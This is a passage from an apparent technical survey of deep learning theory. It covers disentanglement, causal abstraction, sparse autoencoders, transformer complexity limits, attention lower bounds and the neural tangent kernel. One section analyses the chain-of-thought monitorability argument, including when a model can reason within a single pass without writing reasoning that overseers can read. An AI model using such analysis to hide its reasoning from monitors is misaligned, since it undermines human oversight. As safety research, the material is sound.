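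$$f(z)\sim z,\qquad \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j}\neq0\ \text{ almost everywhere, for all } i,j.$$

We can build such a function for the uniform factors by converting each one to the Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotating, and converting back. The point $(0.84, 0.50)$ becomes $(1,0)$, then $(0.71,-0.71)$, and finally $(0.76, 0.24)$. If we lower only the first original factor to 0.50, both new factors change, from $(0.76, 0.24)$ to $(0.50, 0.50)$. A method that uses only the pictures cannot distinguish the old factors from the new ones, and no representation is disentangled with respect to both. Hyvärinen and Pajunen obtained similar results in 1999.

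### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether existing methods worked anyway. They trained six variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a few numbers (ten here) and reconstructs the picture from them. The variants add different penalties meant to encourage disentanglement. The researchers trained each variant at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds, on seven sets of simple images whose true factors they knew. They scored the resulting models, more than 12,000 in total, with six measures of disentanglement.

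Some runs scored well, but scores depended heavily on the random seed. The choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variance in scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent, and the seed accounted for the rest. Many runs with a bad penalty strength but a lucky seed beat runs with a good penalty strength and an unlucky seed.

They also could not find a reliable way to pick out the good runs without knowing the true factors. Reconstruction error and similar scores showed no clear pattern. They then compared the settings that had scored best on one seed with a randomly chosen model. The chosen settings did at least as well 80.7 percent of the time on the same dataset and measure, but only 59.3 percent on a different dataset, and 54.9 percent when the measure changed too. The theorem partly explains this. The entangled and disentangled programs produce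 the same pictures, so any score that depends only on how well a model matches the distribution of pictures must be the same for both.

However, good runs are still possible, because the theorem shows only that no method can succeed for every possible way of generating the data, and real data come from particular ones. A network of limited size, trained by gradient descent, also favours some equivalent solutions over others. For example, it may learn to draw squares from size and brightness more easily than from two mixtures of them. Locatello and colleagues point out that recovery requires both a method biased towards certain solutions and data for which those solutions are the true ones. A method that favours one number per moving object would do well on pictures of separately moving objects and badly on objects that move in pairs. The theorem therefore justifies asking anyone who claims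 to recover factors from unlabelled data to state which bias they rely on and to test the method on data with known factors.

Locatello and colleagues considered how to choose good models without labels an open problem. They also encouraged work outside the purely unsupervised setting, using extra information such as groups of related pictures, the order of frames in a video, or the effects of actions. Hyvärinen and Morioka had already proved an identifiability result for data with temporal structure in 2016, and Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner extended the approach in 2018 to other *auxiliary variables*, which are extra observations that accompany each data point.

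The Gaussian example shows why an auxiliary variable helps. Suppose each picture comes with a label, A or B, and size has variance 1 under A but 4 under B, while brightness has variance 1 under both. Among the B pictures, the rotated factors have covariance

$$\mathbb E[u_1u_2]=\tfrac12\big(\mathbb E[z_2^2]-\mathbb E[z_1^2]\big)=\tfrac12(1-4)=-1.5.$$

The rotated coordinates $u_1$ and $u_2$ are no longer independent, so a method that requires independence within each label rejects this rotation, even though the labels don't give any picture's size or brightness. Nonlinear mixing requires much more variation between labels. Pairs of pictures that share a factor help in a similar way. If two squares have the same brightness but different sizes, $z_2$ stays the same while $u_1$ and $u_2$ both change.

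### Matching any network to any algorithm

Interpretability researchers can intervene on a network and watch what changes, which gives them an advantage over someone who only sees pictures. Many use *causal abstraction*, a framework in which a network implements an algorithm if the two respond the same way to corresponding interventions.

Suppose a network receives two pairs of objects, left and right, and answers yes if both pairs are equal or if neither is. One algorithm works out whether the left pair is equal, does the same for the right pair, and compares the two answers. To test whether the network stores the answer for the left pair, researchers run it on a base input and a source input, copy part of a hidden layer from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish. If both pairs are equal in the base input and the left pair is unequal in the source input, copying the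 part that stores this answer should change the output from yes to no.

Networks rarely represent such a variable in a separate set of neurons. Researchers therefore apply an invertible function, the *alignment map*, to the layer, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and apply the inverse. They train the map so that swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts, and measure its accuracy on new swaps.

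Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, this test can match any network to any algorithm for the task. They make five assumptions:

- There are countably many possible inputs, as with finite strings of text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
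- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's variables in order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because the activations still identify the input. An unrestricted map can in effect look up the input, compute the algorithm's variable, and put the answer in one coordinate. After a swap, the inverse map only has to return activations that lead to the required output, and the third assumption guarantees that some exist. Because the map carries out the algorithm's computation, a perfect match shows nothing about how the network produces its output. Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem does not show that anyone could learn it from limited data.

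They therefore trained maps of increasing complexity. On the four-object task, the most complex maps reached over 80 percent accuracy on a small network with random, untrained weights. They also tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Kristi gave it to", where the model must name the other person mentioned earlier. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned this task, but nonlinear maps matched the algorithm to models of every size, and perfectly to the untrained ones. The theorem does not cover the networks that had not learned the task, because it assumes that the network solves it. Learned maps also fell short of the theorem's result for one of the three algorithms for the four-object task, where accuracy stayed near 50 percent, apparently because the map was too small to fit the required function.

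The original training and test sentences were different but shared many names. When Sutter and colleagues tested with names that did not appear in the training sentences, the alignment failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, nonlinear maps still matched perfectly and linear maps did reasonably well. In this experiment, the stricter test of generalization distinguished the trained network from the random one, which the original test could not do.

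Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and compare it to an old philosophical puzzle from Putnam and Searle, who argued that under loose enough definitions, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm in this minimal sense, because the map gives control over the network's outputs. But they deny that every such claim explains much. People usually want an explanation that predicts what a system will do on new inputs or after more training, and a map that doesn't reflect how the network works is unlikely to provide one. The paper therefore favours restricting the maps according to what one wants to explain. Linear maps are the usual choice, and the paper cites work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located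 with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task.

This is a good reply, but linearity alone is not enough. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that linear maps can join two unrelated directions in a network. Suppose one coordinate $d$ records the gender of a sentence's subject, with $-1$ for "man" and $+1$ for "woman", and another coordinate $s$ controls whether the next verb is singular (negative) or plural (positive). All the subjects are singular, so $s=-1$. A swap under a linear map reads a value along one direction $r$ and writes the difference along another direction $c$:

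$$h'=h_{\text{base}}+\big(r\cdot h_{\text{source}}-r\cdot h_{\text{base}}\big)\,c,\qquad r\cdot c=1.$$

With $r=(1,0)$ and $c=(1,1)$, swapping "woman" into a sentence about a man moves the state from $(-1,-1)$ to $(1,1)$, and the verb becomes plural. The network doesn't use gender to choose between "is" and "are", but this result makes it look as if it does. A pure rotation must read and write along the same direction, so in this example it can raise $s$ by at most 1, to the border between singular and plural.

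Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that suitable linear maps exist whenever a network has two such directions and the groups of inputs are far enough apart. They then found the false gender feature in Pythia-1b, using a rotation followed by a linear map on only two coordinates. The same kind of map found a feature in Llama-3.1-8b that appeared to carry the one in two-digit addition. A swap could change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But deleting those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, so it hardly needed them to add. This is strong evidence that the carry feature is also false, but not proof, because other parts of a model can compensate for a deletion. The carry feature is the more worrying case because an earlier benchmark had treated it as a plausible part of how the model adds, whereas nobody would have proposed the gender feature.

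### Recovering features with sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* searches for a network's features without starting from a particular algorithm. It approximates each vector of activations $x$ as

$$x\approx Dz,$$

where the columns of the *dictionary* $D$ are directions and the code $z$ gives the strength of each. There are many more directions than activation coordinates, but only a few entries of $z$ may be nonzero at once. Researchers interpret each direction as a feature by looking at the text that activates it. Some hoped to list every feature in a model this way and then check safety properties, such as that it will never lie.

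Sparsity can remove the rotation problem. Suppose two features point along the axes of a plane and only one is active at a time, so the data form a cross. Describing the point $(3,0)$ takes one number in the true dictionary but two, each of size 2.12, in a dictionary rotated by 45 degrees. Choosing the dictionary that gives the sparser description therefore recovers the axes. If both features were usually active, the true dictionary would not have this advantage.

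Recovery theorems rely on the strong assumption that activations are sums of sparse features, each with a fixed direction. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every active input has just one feature, a large enough sparse autoencoder recovers the true features and this solution is unique. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows several features per data point, up to a fixed cap, and does not require knowing the total number of features in advance. According to the paper, recovery becomes much harder, or even impossible, if its conditions fail. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check these assumptions against.

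Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore ask only whether independent training runs agree. Even a perfectly reproducible dictionary does not guarantee this, as they prove in an impossibility theorem. For a simple example, take a dictionary containing $d_1=(1,0)$, $d_2=(0,1)$ and $d_3=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. Then

$$(2,1)=2d_1+d_2=d_1+\sqrt2\,d_3.$$

Both codes are exact and use two features, but $d_2$ could be active in one run and $d_3$ in another. Nelson and colleagues also give conditions under which the codes are nearly unique. The most important is that the features in any two observed codes, taken together, are close to perpendicular. The three directions above fail this condition because they lie in one plane. Researchers can measure this condition on a trained autoencoder. Modified designs based on this analysis were more stable and reconstructed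 the activations better.

Ordinary sparse autoencoders are far from recovering a unique set of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights, then matched their features. With about 32,000 features on one layer of Pythia 160M, 42 percent had a close counterpart. With 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30 percent did. When they trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight, and many of these had clear interpretations. An auditor who finds no feature for deception in one autoencoder's dictionary should not conclude that the model has none. An older training method, which penalizes the total size of the feature activations instead of fixing the number of active features,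 gave more consistent features across seeds. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations but not a complete list of the features a model truly uses.

Later evidence suggests that the missing features matter less than these percentages imply. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs, though this study used a looser matching rule and a smaller dictionary than Paulo and Belrose. Most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The unstable ones tended to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments, and removing them did little harm to reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

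The unstable features also occupied much the same subspace in every run, though their individual directions differed. This resembles the rotated Gaussians, where the data determine the plane but not the axes within it. The subspace's effective dimension is around 60 percent of the full space, which makes the overlap less striking. Still, it suggests that researchers could sometimes report a reproducible subspace when they cannot defend a list of individual features.

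Stability alone also does not show that a feature reflects something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found that automatic methods still produced plausible explanations for the features. One likely reason is that text itself has a great deal of structure, and a random network preserves some of it. Researchers can run the same analysis on an untrained copy of a model to get a baseline for how many of its apparent features require no learning.

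## What transformers can compute, and how fast

Language models are transformers, and theorists have proved limits on what a transformer can compute, whatever its weights. These limits apply to trained models too, but most are asymptotic, and many are conditional, meaning they hold only if some unproved conjecture is true.

A transformer represents each of $n$ input tokens as a vector. In every layer, an *attention head* computes three new vectors for each token $i$, a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and outputs

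$$o_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{q_i\cdot k_j}\,v_j}{\sum_j e^{q_i\cdot k_j}}.$$

An attention head outputs an average of the tokens' values, giving the most weight to tokens whose keys match the query. Each layer has several heads, followed by a small network that processes each token separately. To write text, a language model makes one *pass* through its layers, emits a token, adds that token to its input, and makes another pass.

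### One pass and many passes

Pérez, Marinković and Barceló proved in 2019 that transformers are *Turing complete*, meaning that for any computer program, some transformer can carry out the same computation. Their construction simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Each token the transformer writes stands for one step of the machine, and the transformer uses attention to retrieve the symbol the machine last left in the current cell of the tape. The construction requires exact numbers so that the network can tell any two positions apart, and it sets no limit on how many tokens the transformer writes.

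In 2023 Merrill and Sabharwal proved a much more restrictive theorem about transformers that must answer in a single pass. If the number of layers is fixed and the number of bits used to store each number grows only as $\log n$, where $n$ is the input length, then every problem such a transformer can solve belongs to the complexity class TC0. Real models easily meet the assumption about bits, since they store numbers in about 16 bits however long the input is.

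TC0 is defined by circuits of threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 when at least a set number of its inputs are 1. The circuits must have the same depth for every input length $n$, and the number of gates may grow no faster than a power of $n$. These circuits can add $n$ numbers of $\log n$ bits each, and they can multiply, divide and approximate exponentials. An attention layer uses only these operations, so a fixed number of layers of gates can compute each layer of the transformer.

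Pérez and colleagues assumed more precision and more steps than Merrill and Sabharwal did, but the extra steps account for most of the difference in what their transformers can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal showed this in 2024 when they kept the precision at $\log n$ bits, generalized the architecture slightly, and let the transformer write intermediate tokens. With a polynomial number of these tokens, such transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time.

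Tracking a ball under one of five cups illustrates what the extra tokens do. The cups stand in a row with the ball under the first, and the task is to find where the ball ends up after a list of $n$ rearrangements. This is among the hardest problems in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to $\log n$. If TC0 and NC1 are different classes, no transformer of the kind Merrill and Sabharwal studied can solve it in a single pass for every $n$. A transformer that can write intermediate tokens can record the ball's position after each rearrangement, because each new position depends only on the previous one and the next rearrangement.

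Nobody appears to have proved that TC0 and NC1 are different. AI systems have been settling questions in complexity theory quickly, but this is not among the several that Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, says were settled within days of each other in late November 2026. The bounds theorists had proved before then were very weak. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks showed in 1997 that a threshold circuit of depth $d$ needs roughly $n^{1+1/2.41^d}$ wires to decide whether the number of ones in its input is odd. For a million inputs and depth 10, this exceeds a million by only 0.2 percent. Chen and Tell showed in 2019 that a bound of the same shape would separate the two classes if it held for one of the hardest problems in NC1 with 2.41 replaced by constants arbitrarily close to 1. So a result that looks like a small improvement would be enough, but nobody seems to have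 found it. The theorem that single-pass transformers lie in TC0 is unconditional, and only the claim that they cannot solve the cup game depends on the conjecture that the two classes differ.

### Parity and longer inputs

The *parity* problem is to decide whether the number of ones in an $n$-bit input is odd. It lies in TC0. In a circuit that solves it, one gate checks for at least one 1, the next for at least two, and so on up to $n$. Adding the outputs of the odd-numbered gates and subtracting those of the even-numbered gates gives 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even.

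Parity is nevertheless very hard for transformers to learn. Hahn identified one reason in 2020. Attention averages over $n$ tokens, so when the weights are spread out, changing one token changes the output by an amount proportional to $1/n$, even though changing any one bit reverses the parity. In 2022, Chiang and Cholak constructed a transformer that computes parity perfectly at every length. It computes the number of ones by averaging, finds the position with that number, and checks whether the position is even. The resulting signal is tiny for long inputs, so they amplified it with layer normalization, a standard rescaling step.

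Hahn and Rofin explained in 2024 why training usually doesn't find a transformer that computes parity. They proved that transformers whose output depends sharply on many input positions are isolated in parameter space, so small changes to the weights destroy the behaviour. In their experiments, the loss around parity solutions became steeper as inputs grew longer, but its steepness changed little for a majority vote over the same bits. If the model may write the running parity after each bit, no single step depends sharply on so many positions, and the task becomes much easier.

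Theory has done better at predicting *length generalization*, whether a model trained on short inputs also succeeds on longer ones. For example, a transformer can copy a string by finding where the token it has just written occurs in the original and writing the token that comes next. This method works at any length if every token is different, but it is ambiguous if tokens repeat. Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that transformers generalize to longer inputs when a short program built from transformer-like operations solves the task at every length. In 2024 Xinting Huang and colleagues proved a version of this idea for an idealized learner that fits all the short inputs while keeping a measure of the network's complexity low, which is not what gradient descent does. They then trained ordinary transformers on a range of tasks, and the theory mostly predicted which tasks the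 models would generalize on. The models generalized when copying distinct tokens, but not when copying repeated tokens or computing parity.

This is good evidence for using the theory on similar tasks, but it covers only small transformers on clean algorithmic problems. To predict whether a large language model's skill at some everyday task extends to longer documents, we would need a description of that task as a program, which nobody has.

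### Whether hard reasoning must appear in the text

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) based a safety argument on the structure of transformers. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a late layer's result can reach an early layer only through a written token. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore go through the text, where people or other programs can read it. Korbak and colleagues distinguished this need to reason in text from a mere tendency to do so, and they acknowledged that some harmful actions may require little reasoning.

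The claim about layers does not depend on a conjecture. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so it cannot run more than 126 in sequence before it outputs a token. But a task requires writing intermediate tokens only if it cannot be rearranged into fewer sequential steps. The limit to TC0, together with the conjecture that NC1 is larger than TC0, is the best-known theoretical support for thinking such tasks exist.

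That support is weak at real sizes, as the cup game shows. A transformer can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, instead of following the ball through each one. A million rearrangements take only 20 rounds. Alman and Yu (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, cite a proof that transformers with depth proportional to $\log n$ can handle every process of this kind, in which a fixed number of states change step by step. Even if each round took two layers, a model with 126 layers could handle $2^{63}$ rearrangements, far more than fit in any context window. The theorem would still be true, since a model of any fixed depth fails at some length, but it wouldn't imply that any existing model has to write down its reasoning about cups.

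Some problems have no known shortcut of this sort, such as working out what an arbitrary program outputs after $n$ steps. Most theorists believe that no method can compress all such computations into a few parallel rounds, so the argument is much stronger for these problems. But it is still a worst-case argument. It implies that some programs have no shortcut, and the particular plan a safety researcher worries about may have one.

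Baliga and Kim (2026), in *The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention*, come closer to what the safety argument needs. They proved, without relying on any conjecture, that certain transformers whose heads each read only a fixed number of top-scoring tokens must write a number of auxiliary tokens proportional to $N$ to multiply two $N$-bit numbers. The result holds for random numbers too, not only for rare worst cases. The theorem does not cover ordinary attention, which takes a weighted average over all tokens. Multiplication is also in TC0, so the more general limit gives no reason to think that ordinary transformers must write anything down to multiply.

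The constants are small too. For one layer and one head that reads a single token, Baliga and Kim give explicit numbers for $N$ above 8,192. At that size the factors have nearly 2,500 decimal digits, and a person multiplying them by hand would need millions of small steps. The theorem shows that a model with two or fewer auxiliary tokens gets the product right at most one time in sixteen.

The safety argument depends on how many sequential steps a particular model can perform in one pass on the tasks that matter, and that number can't be derived from these theorems. Researchers can estimate it by having the model answer increasingly long problems immediately and recording the length at which its accuracy collapses, but they would have to repeat this for each new model. The theorems also deal with the number of tokens and not their meaning, so it is a further empirical assumption that people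 can understand the written steps. Korbak and colleagues' premise is plausible for long, intricate tasks, but its support comes mainly from the architecture and from such measurements.

### The quadratic cost of attention

Other theorems concern speed. The usual attention algorithm calculates a score $q_i\cdot k_j$ for every pair of the $n$ tokens, which for a million tokens means $10^{12}$ scores in each head. The inputs and outputs are far smaller, about $nd$ numbers if each vector has $d$ coordinates, so a better algorithm might compute the outputs without calculating every score.

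It can if the scores are close to zero. Then $e^s$ is about $1+s$, and for values that are single numbers, the numerator of the attention formula becomes

$$\sum_j (1+q_i\cdot k_j)\,v_j=\sum_j v_j+q_i\cdot\sum_j k_jv_j.$$

Neither sum on the right depends on the query, so an algorithm can compute both once and reuse them for every token. The total time is then proportional to $n$. Larger scores require polynomials of higher degree, which have many more terms.

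Alman and Song showed where this approach stops working in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (2023). They took vectors with dimension proportional to $\log n$ and divided each score by the dimension. Let $B$ be the largest entry in any query, key or value. If $B$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$, their algorithm runs in nearly linear time. They also proved that if a conjecture called the *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (SETH) is true, no algorithm can run in time $n^{2-\delta}$ for any fixed $\delta>0$ when $B$ is at least a certain multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$.

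Their lower bound also assumes that the algorithm must be extremely accurate, with an error of at most $n^{-C_a}$ for some constant $C_a$. The proof reduces a search for near neighbours among strings of bits to attention, and combining its definitions gives

$$C_a=2+\frac{40}{\epsilon}\left(1+\frac{1}{r}\right).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the slack allowed in the search and $r$ is the fraction of bits in which near neighbours may differ. Both are at most 1, so $C_a$ is at least 82. For a thousand tokens the permitted error is below $10^{-245}$, and for a million tokens it is smaller than any positive number that a standard 64-bit format can store. Alman and Song didn't try to optimize these constants, and a different proof might allow a larger error. But the theorem as proved covers a level of accuracy that nobody requires of a language model.

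### The refutation of SETH

SETH is a conjecture about the $k$-SAT problem. The input is a list of clauses, such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_5$", each with at most $k$ terms, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the $N$ variables satisfies them all. Exhaustive search tries all $2^N$ assignments. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that even 3-SAT takes time at least $2^{cN}$ for some fixed $c>0$. SETH is the conjecture that no algorithm is much faster than exhaustive search when $k$ is large, meaning that for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a $k$ for which no algorithm solves $k$-SAT in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)N}$.

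In October 2026 OpenAI refuted both hypotheses with an algorithm that an AI model had found, and Anthropic soon released its own refutation. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm for $m$ clauses and any fixed $k$ as

$$(N+m)^{O(1)}\;2^{O\left(N\log\log N/\sqrt{\log N}\right)}.$$

The fraction $\log\log N/\sqrt{\log N}$ tends to zero, so the exponent eventually falls below $cN$ for every positive $c$. That is enough to refute ETH, and therefore SETH.

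In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the refutation's own parameter choices to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm does anything other than exhaustive search. The version that attains the stated running time searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and the simpler version in the main text does so on every input with fewer than $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. The observable universe has roughly $2^{266}$ atoms, so no computer could store a formula on which either version saves any work.

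The formula for the running time gives some idea of why. At $N=2^{131071}$, $\log\log N$ is 17 and $\sqrt{\log N}$ is about 362, so the fraction $\log\log N/\sqrt{\log N}$ is about 1/21. The $O$ in the exponent hides a constant, and a constant of about 21 would cancel the saving. For a thousand variables, the fraction is slightly above 1, so there would be no saving even if the constant were 1. Szeider's thresholds are for OpenAI's algorithm, and a later algorithm could have a much lower threshold.

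SETH was a claim about all sufficiently large inputs, so a refutation that holds only at unreachable sizes still shows that it is false. But the refutation has no bearing on how long any real formula takes to solve. The lower bounds that relied on SETH were also asymptotic. Even if SETH had been true, they would not have implied that attention over a million tokens must take anything like $10^{12}$ steps.

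### Orthogonal vectors

Alman and Song proved that if SETH is true, then attention is slow. If SETH is false, their theorem still holds, but it gives no reason to think attention is slow, and the lower bound would need another premise. The theorem would give no reason to think attention is fast either, and Computational Complexity makes the same point about the consequences of ETH and SETH in general.

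The natural candidate is the *orthogonal vectors* problem, which is to decide whether two lists of $n$ vectors of zeros and ones contain a pair, one from each list, with $a\cdot b=0$. If each vector records which key words a document contains, such a pair is two documents with no key word in common. Checking every pair takes about $n^2$ steps. The *orthogonal vectors hypothesis* is that no algorithm can solve the problem in $n^{2-\delta}$ steps, for any constant $\delta>0$, once the dimension grows faster than $\log n$.

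SETH implies this hypothesis. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (Zhou, 2026) illustrates the argument with the clauses ($x_1$ or $y_1$), (not $x_1$ or $y_2$), and ($x_2$ or not $y_1$). The variables are split into an $x$ half and a $y$ half. Each assignment to one half gives a vector with a 0 for every clause it satisfies and a 1 for every other clause. Setting $x_1$ false and $x_2$ true gives $(1,0,0)$, and setting $y_1$ true and $y_2$ false gives $(0,1,1)$. These vectors are orthogonal, so every clause is satisfied by at least one half, and the two assignments together satisfy the whole formula. With $N$ variables, each half has a list of $2^{N/2}$ vectors. An algorithm that solved orthogonal vectors in less than quadratic time would therefore solve $k$-SAT faster than SETH allows.

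The argument works only in that direction. A fast algorithm for $k$-SAT doesn't yield a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors, because two arbitrary lists of vectors need not come from a short formula. OpenAI's algorithm therefore doesn't refute the orthogonal vectors hypothesis, but it removes what used to be the main argument for it.

From that hypothesis, the quadratic bound on attention follows quite directly. Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, give a short reduction, which works as follows for orthogonal vectors. Let the queries be $-\beta a_i$, with $\beta=4\ln n$, and let each $b_j$ serve as both a key and a value. The output $o_i$ is then a weighted average of the $b_j$, and

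$$a_i\cdot o_i=\sum_j p_{ij}\,(a_i\cdot b_j),$$

where $p_{ij}$ are the attention weights. This is an average of the inner products that strongly favours the smallest. One can show that it exceeds the smallest by at most $(\ln n)/\beta$, which is $\tfrac14$. If $a_i$ has an orthogonal partner, the result is at most $\tfrac14$, and if not, it is at least 1. An error of up to $1/(4d)$ in each coordinate of $o_i$ shifts the result by at most $\tfrac14$, so the two cases remain distinguishable. One attention computation and about $nd$ further steps therefore solve the orthogonal vectors problem. If the hypothesis is true, no algorithm can compute attention to this accuracy in time $n^{2-\delta}$ on all inputs.

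However, Alman and Song's sharp threshold at $\sqrt{\log n}$ carries over only if the theorem they used for the hardness of near-neighbour search also does, and that theorem was stated under SETH.

It is harder to judge how much to trust the orthogonal vectors hypothesis. The best evidence for it is that people have looked for faster algorithms and have beaten quadratic time only for dimensions proportional to $\log n$ (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature*). Zhou proposes relying instead on a 2026 conjecture about special formulas whose clauses lengthen as $\log N$, whereas OpenAI's running time is for a fixed clause length $k$. Zhou shows that this conjecture would make orthogonal vectors hard for deterministic algorithms in a somewhat higher dimension, which would be enough for attention. However, the conjecture is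 only months old, and SETH survived for more than twenty years before it was refuted.

One lower bound no longer needs any such conjecture. In *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers*, Saha, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked whether computing all the heads of a transformer together could take fewer operations than computing them one at a time. They proved that with $L$ layers, $H$ heads per layer and vectors as long as the input, the computation takes at least about $LHn^{\omega}$ arithmetic operations, provided that $\omega>2$, where $\omega$ is the exponent for multiplying two $n\times n$ matrices. Many researchers expected $\omega$ to be exactly 2, but Aaronson reports that OpenAI proved in November 2026 that it is 9/4, so the condition holds. However, this bound applies to short inputs in very wide models. For long inputs, Saha and colleagues have a bound of about $LHn^2$, which relies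 on SETH or on a version of the orthogonal vectors hypothesis for triples.

### Approximate attention

The lower bounds leave several ways for attention to be fast. One is to fix the dimension while $n$ grows. Gupta and colleagues found an algorithm that runs in about $n^{2-1/d}$ steps with entries of any realistic size, and Huang and Chen lowered this to

$$n^{\,2-\frac{2}{\lfloor d/2\rfloor+1}}.$$

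In two or three dimensions this is nearly linear. A typical head in a language model has 128 dimensions, which makes the exponent about 1.97. This upper bound is therefore as far from practice as the lower bounds are, since for a million tokens it would save a factor of about 1.5 over $n^2$, before counting the constants and logarithms that the formula leaves out.

A more useful way around these lower bounds is to accept some error. Alman and Song's theorem does not rule out a fast algorithm with an error of one percent. The reduction from orthogonal vectors allows a larger error than their theorem does, but the error must still be below $1/(4d)$, where $d$ is the dimension. If $d$ is $(\ln n)^2$, then for a million tokens $d$ is about 190 and the permitted error is about 0.0013. Many language models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can round a number just below 1 by 0.002,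 so their attention is already less accurate than the reduction requires.

Zharkov, Padaki and colleagues (2026), in *Attention via Black-Box Vector Search*, show how far approximation can go. Suppose a search index can quickly return the keys with the largest inner product with a query. An obvious method is to average only over those keys, but this goes wrong when thousands of tokens with small weights together matter as much as a few with large ones. Zharkov and colleagues instead choose a random number $u_j$ between 0 and 1 for each key, and retrieve the keys with the highest *priority* $e^{q\cdot k_j}/u_j$. Most of these have large weights, but a few light keys get in by luck, and the algorithm counts them for more to represent the others. Since

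$$\log\frac{e^{q\cdot k_j}}{u_j}=q\cdot k_j-\log u_j=(q,1)\cdot(k_j,-\log u_j),$$

an ordinary search index can find the highest priorities once each key has one extra coordinate.

The method needs only about $1/\varepsilon^2$ keys per query to keep the error to at most $\varepsilon$ times the length of the longest value vector, with probability at least two thirds. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ that is on the order of a hundred keys, regardless of input length. The researchers built the method into Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, and tested it on ten kinds of task with inputs of 128,000 tokens. The method was more accurate than the usual ones for the same number of retrieved keys. They also ran a few examples with a million tokens on a larger model, with encouraging results.

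This is consistent with the orthogonal vectors hypothesis. If the search were always fast, the method would solve the orthogonal vectors problem in less than quadratic time, so under the hypothesis the search must be slow on some inputs. In these tests, the keys of a trained model evidently weren't among the worst of those inputs.

The same caution applies to Alman and Yu's theorems. They proved, under SETH, that no model running in less than quadratic time can always find the most similar or least similar pair in a collection of documents, while a transformer with a single attention head can. This limit applies to Mamba, which replaces attention with a mechanism that runs in close to linear time. The least-similar result needs only the orthogonal vectors hypothesis, because that case includes the orthogonal vectors problem. The theorems are a good reason not to expect a faster architecture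 to match attention on every input. Developers have to measure whether it does worse on the documents people actually give it.

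## Infinitely wide networks and the neural tangent kernel

In 2018 theorists identified a limit in which they could describe training almost completely, whereas existence theorems do not establish what training finds. As a network's width grows without bound under a particular scaling of its weights, gradient descent becomes kernel regression, a much older statistical method that predicts the output for a new input by comparing that input with the training inputs. Many theorists built on this result, and experimenters have compared its predictions with real networks in some detail.

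### Many small changes that add up

One hidden layer is enough to see why the limit is so simple. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, studied a network with $m$ neurons and the form

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}a_r\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_r\cdot x).$$

Each output weight $a_r$ is $+1$ or $-1$, chosen at random and then held fixed. The entries of each $w_r$ start as independent Gaussians with variance 1, and every input has length 1. Each term in the sum has size about $1/\sqrt m$ and a random sign. The terms mostly cancel, like the steps of a random walk, so the starting output $f_0$ is of order 1.

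Suppose we train this network on a single example $x$ with target $y$, using the loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$ and gradient flow. Neurons that are off for this input do not move. For a neuron that is on,

$$\frac{dw_r}{dt}=\frac{a_r}{\sqrt m}\,(y-f)\,x.$$

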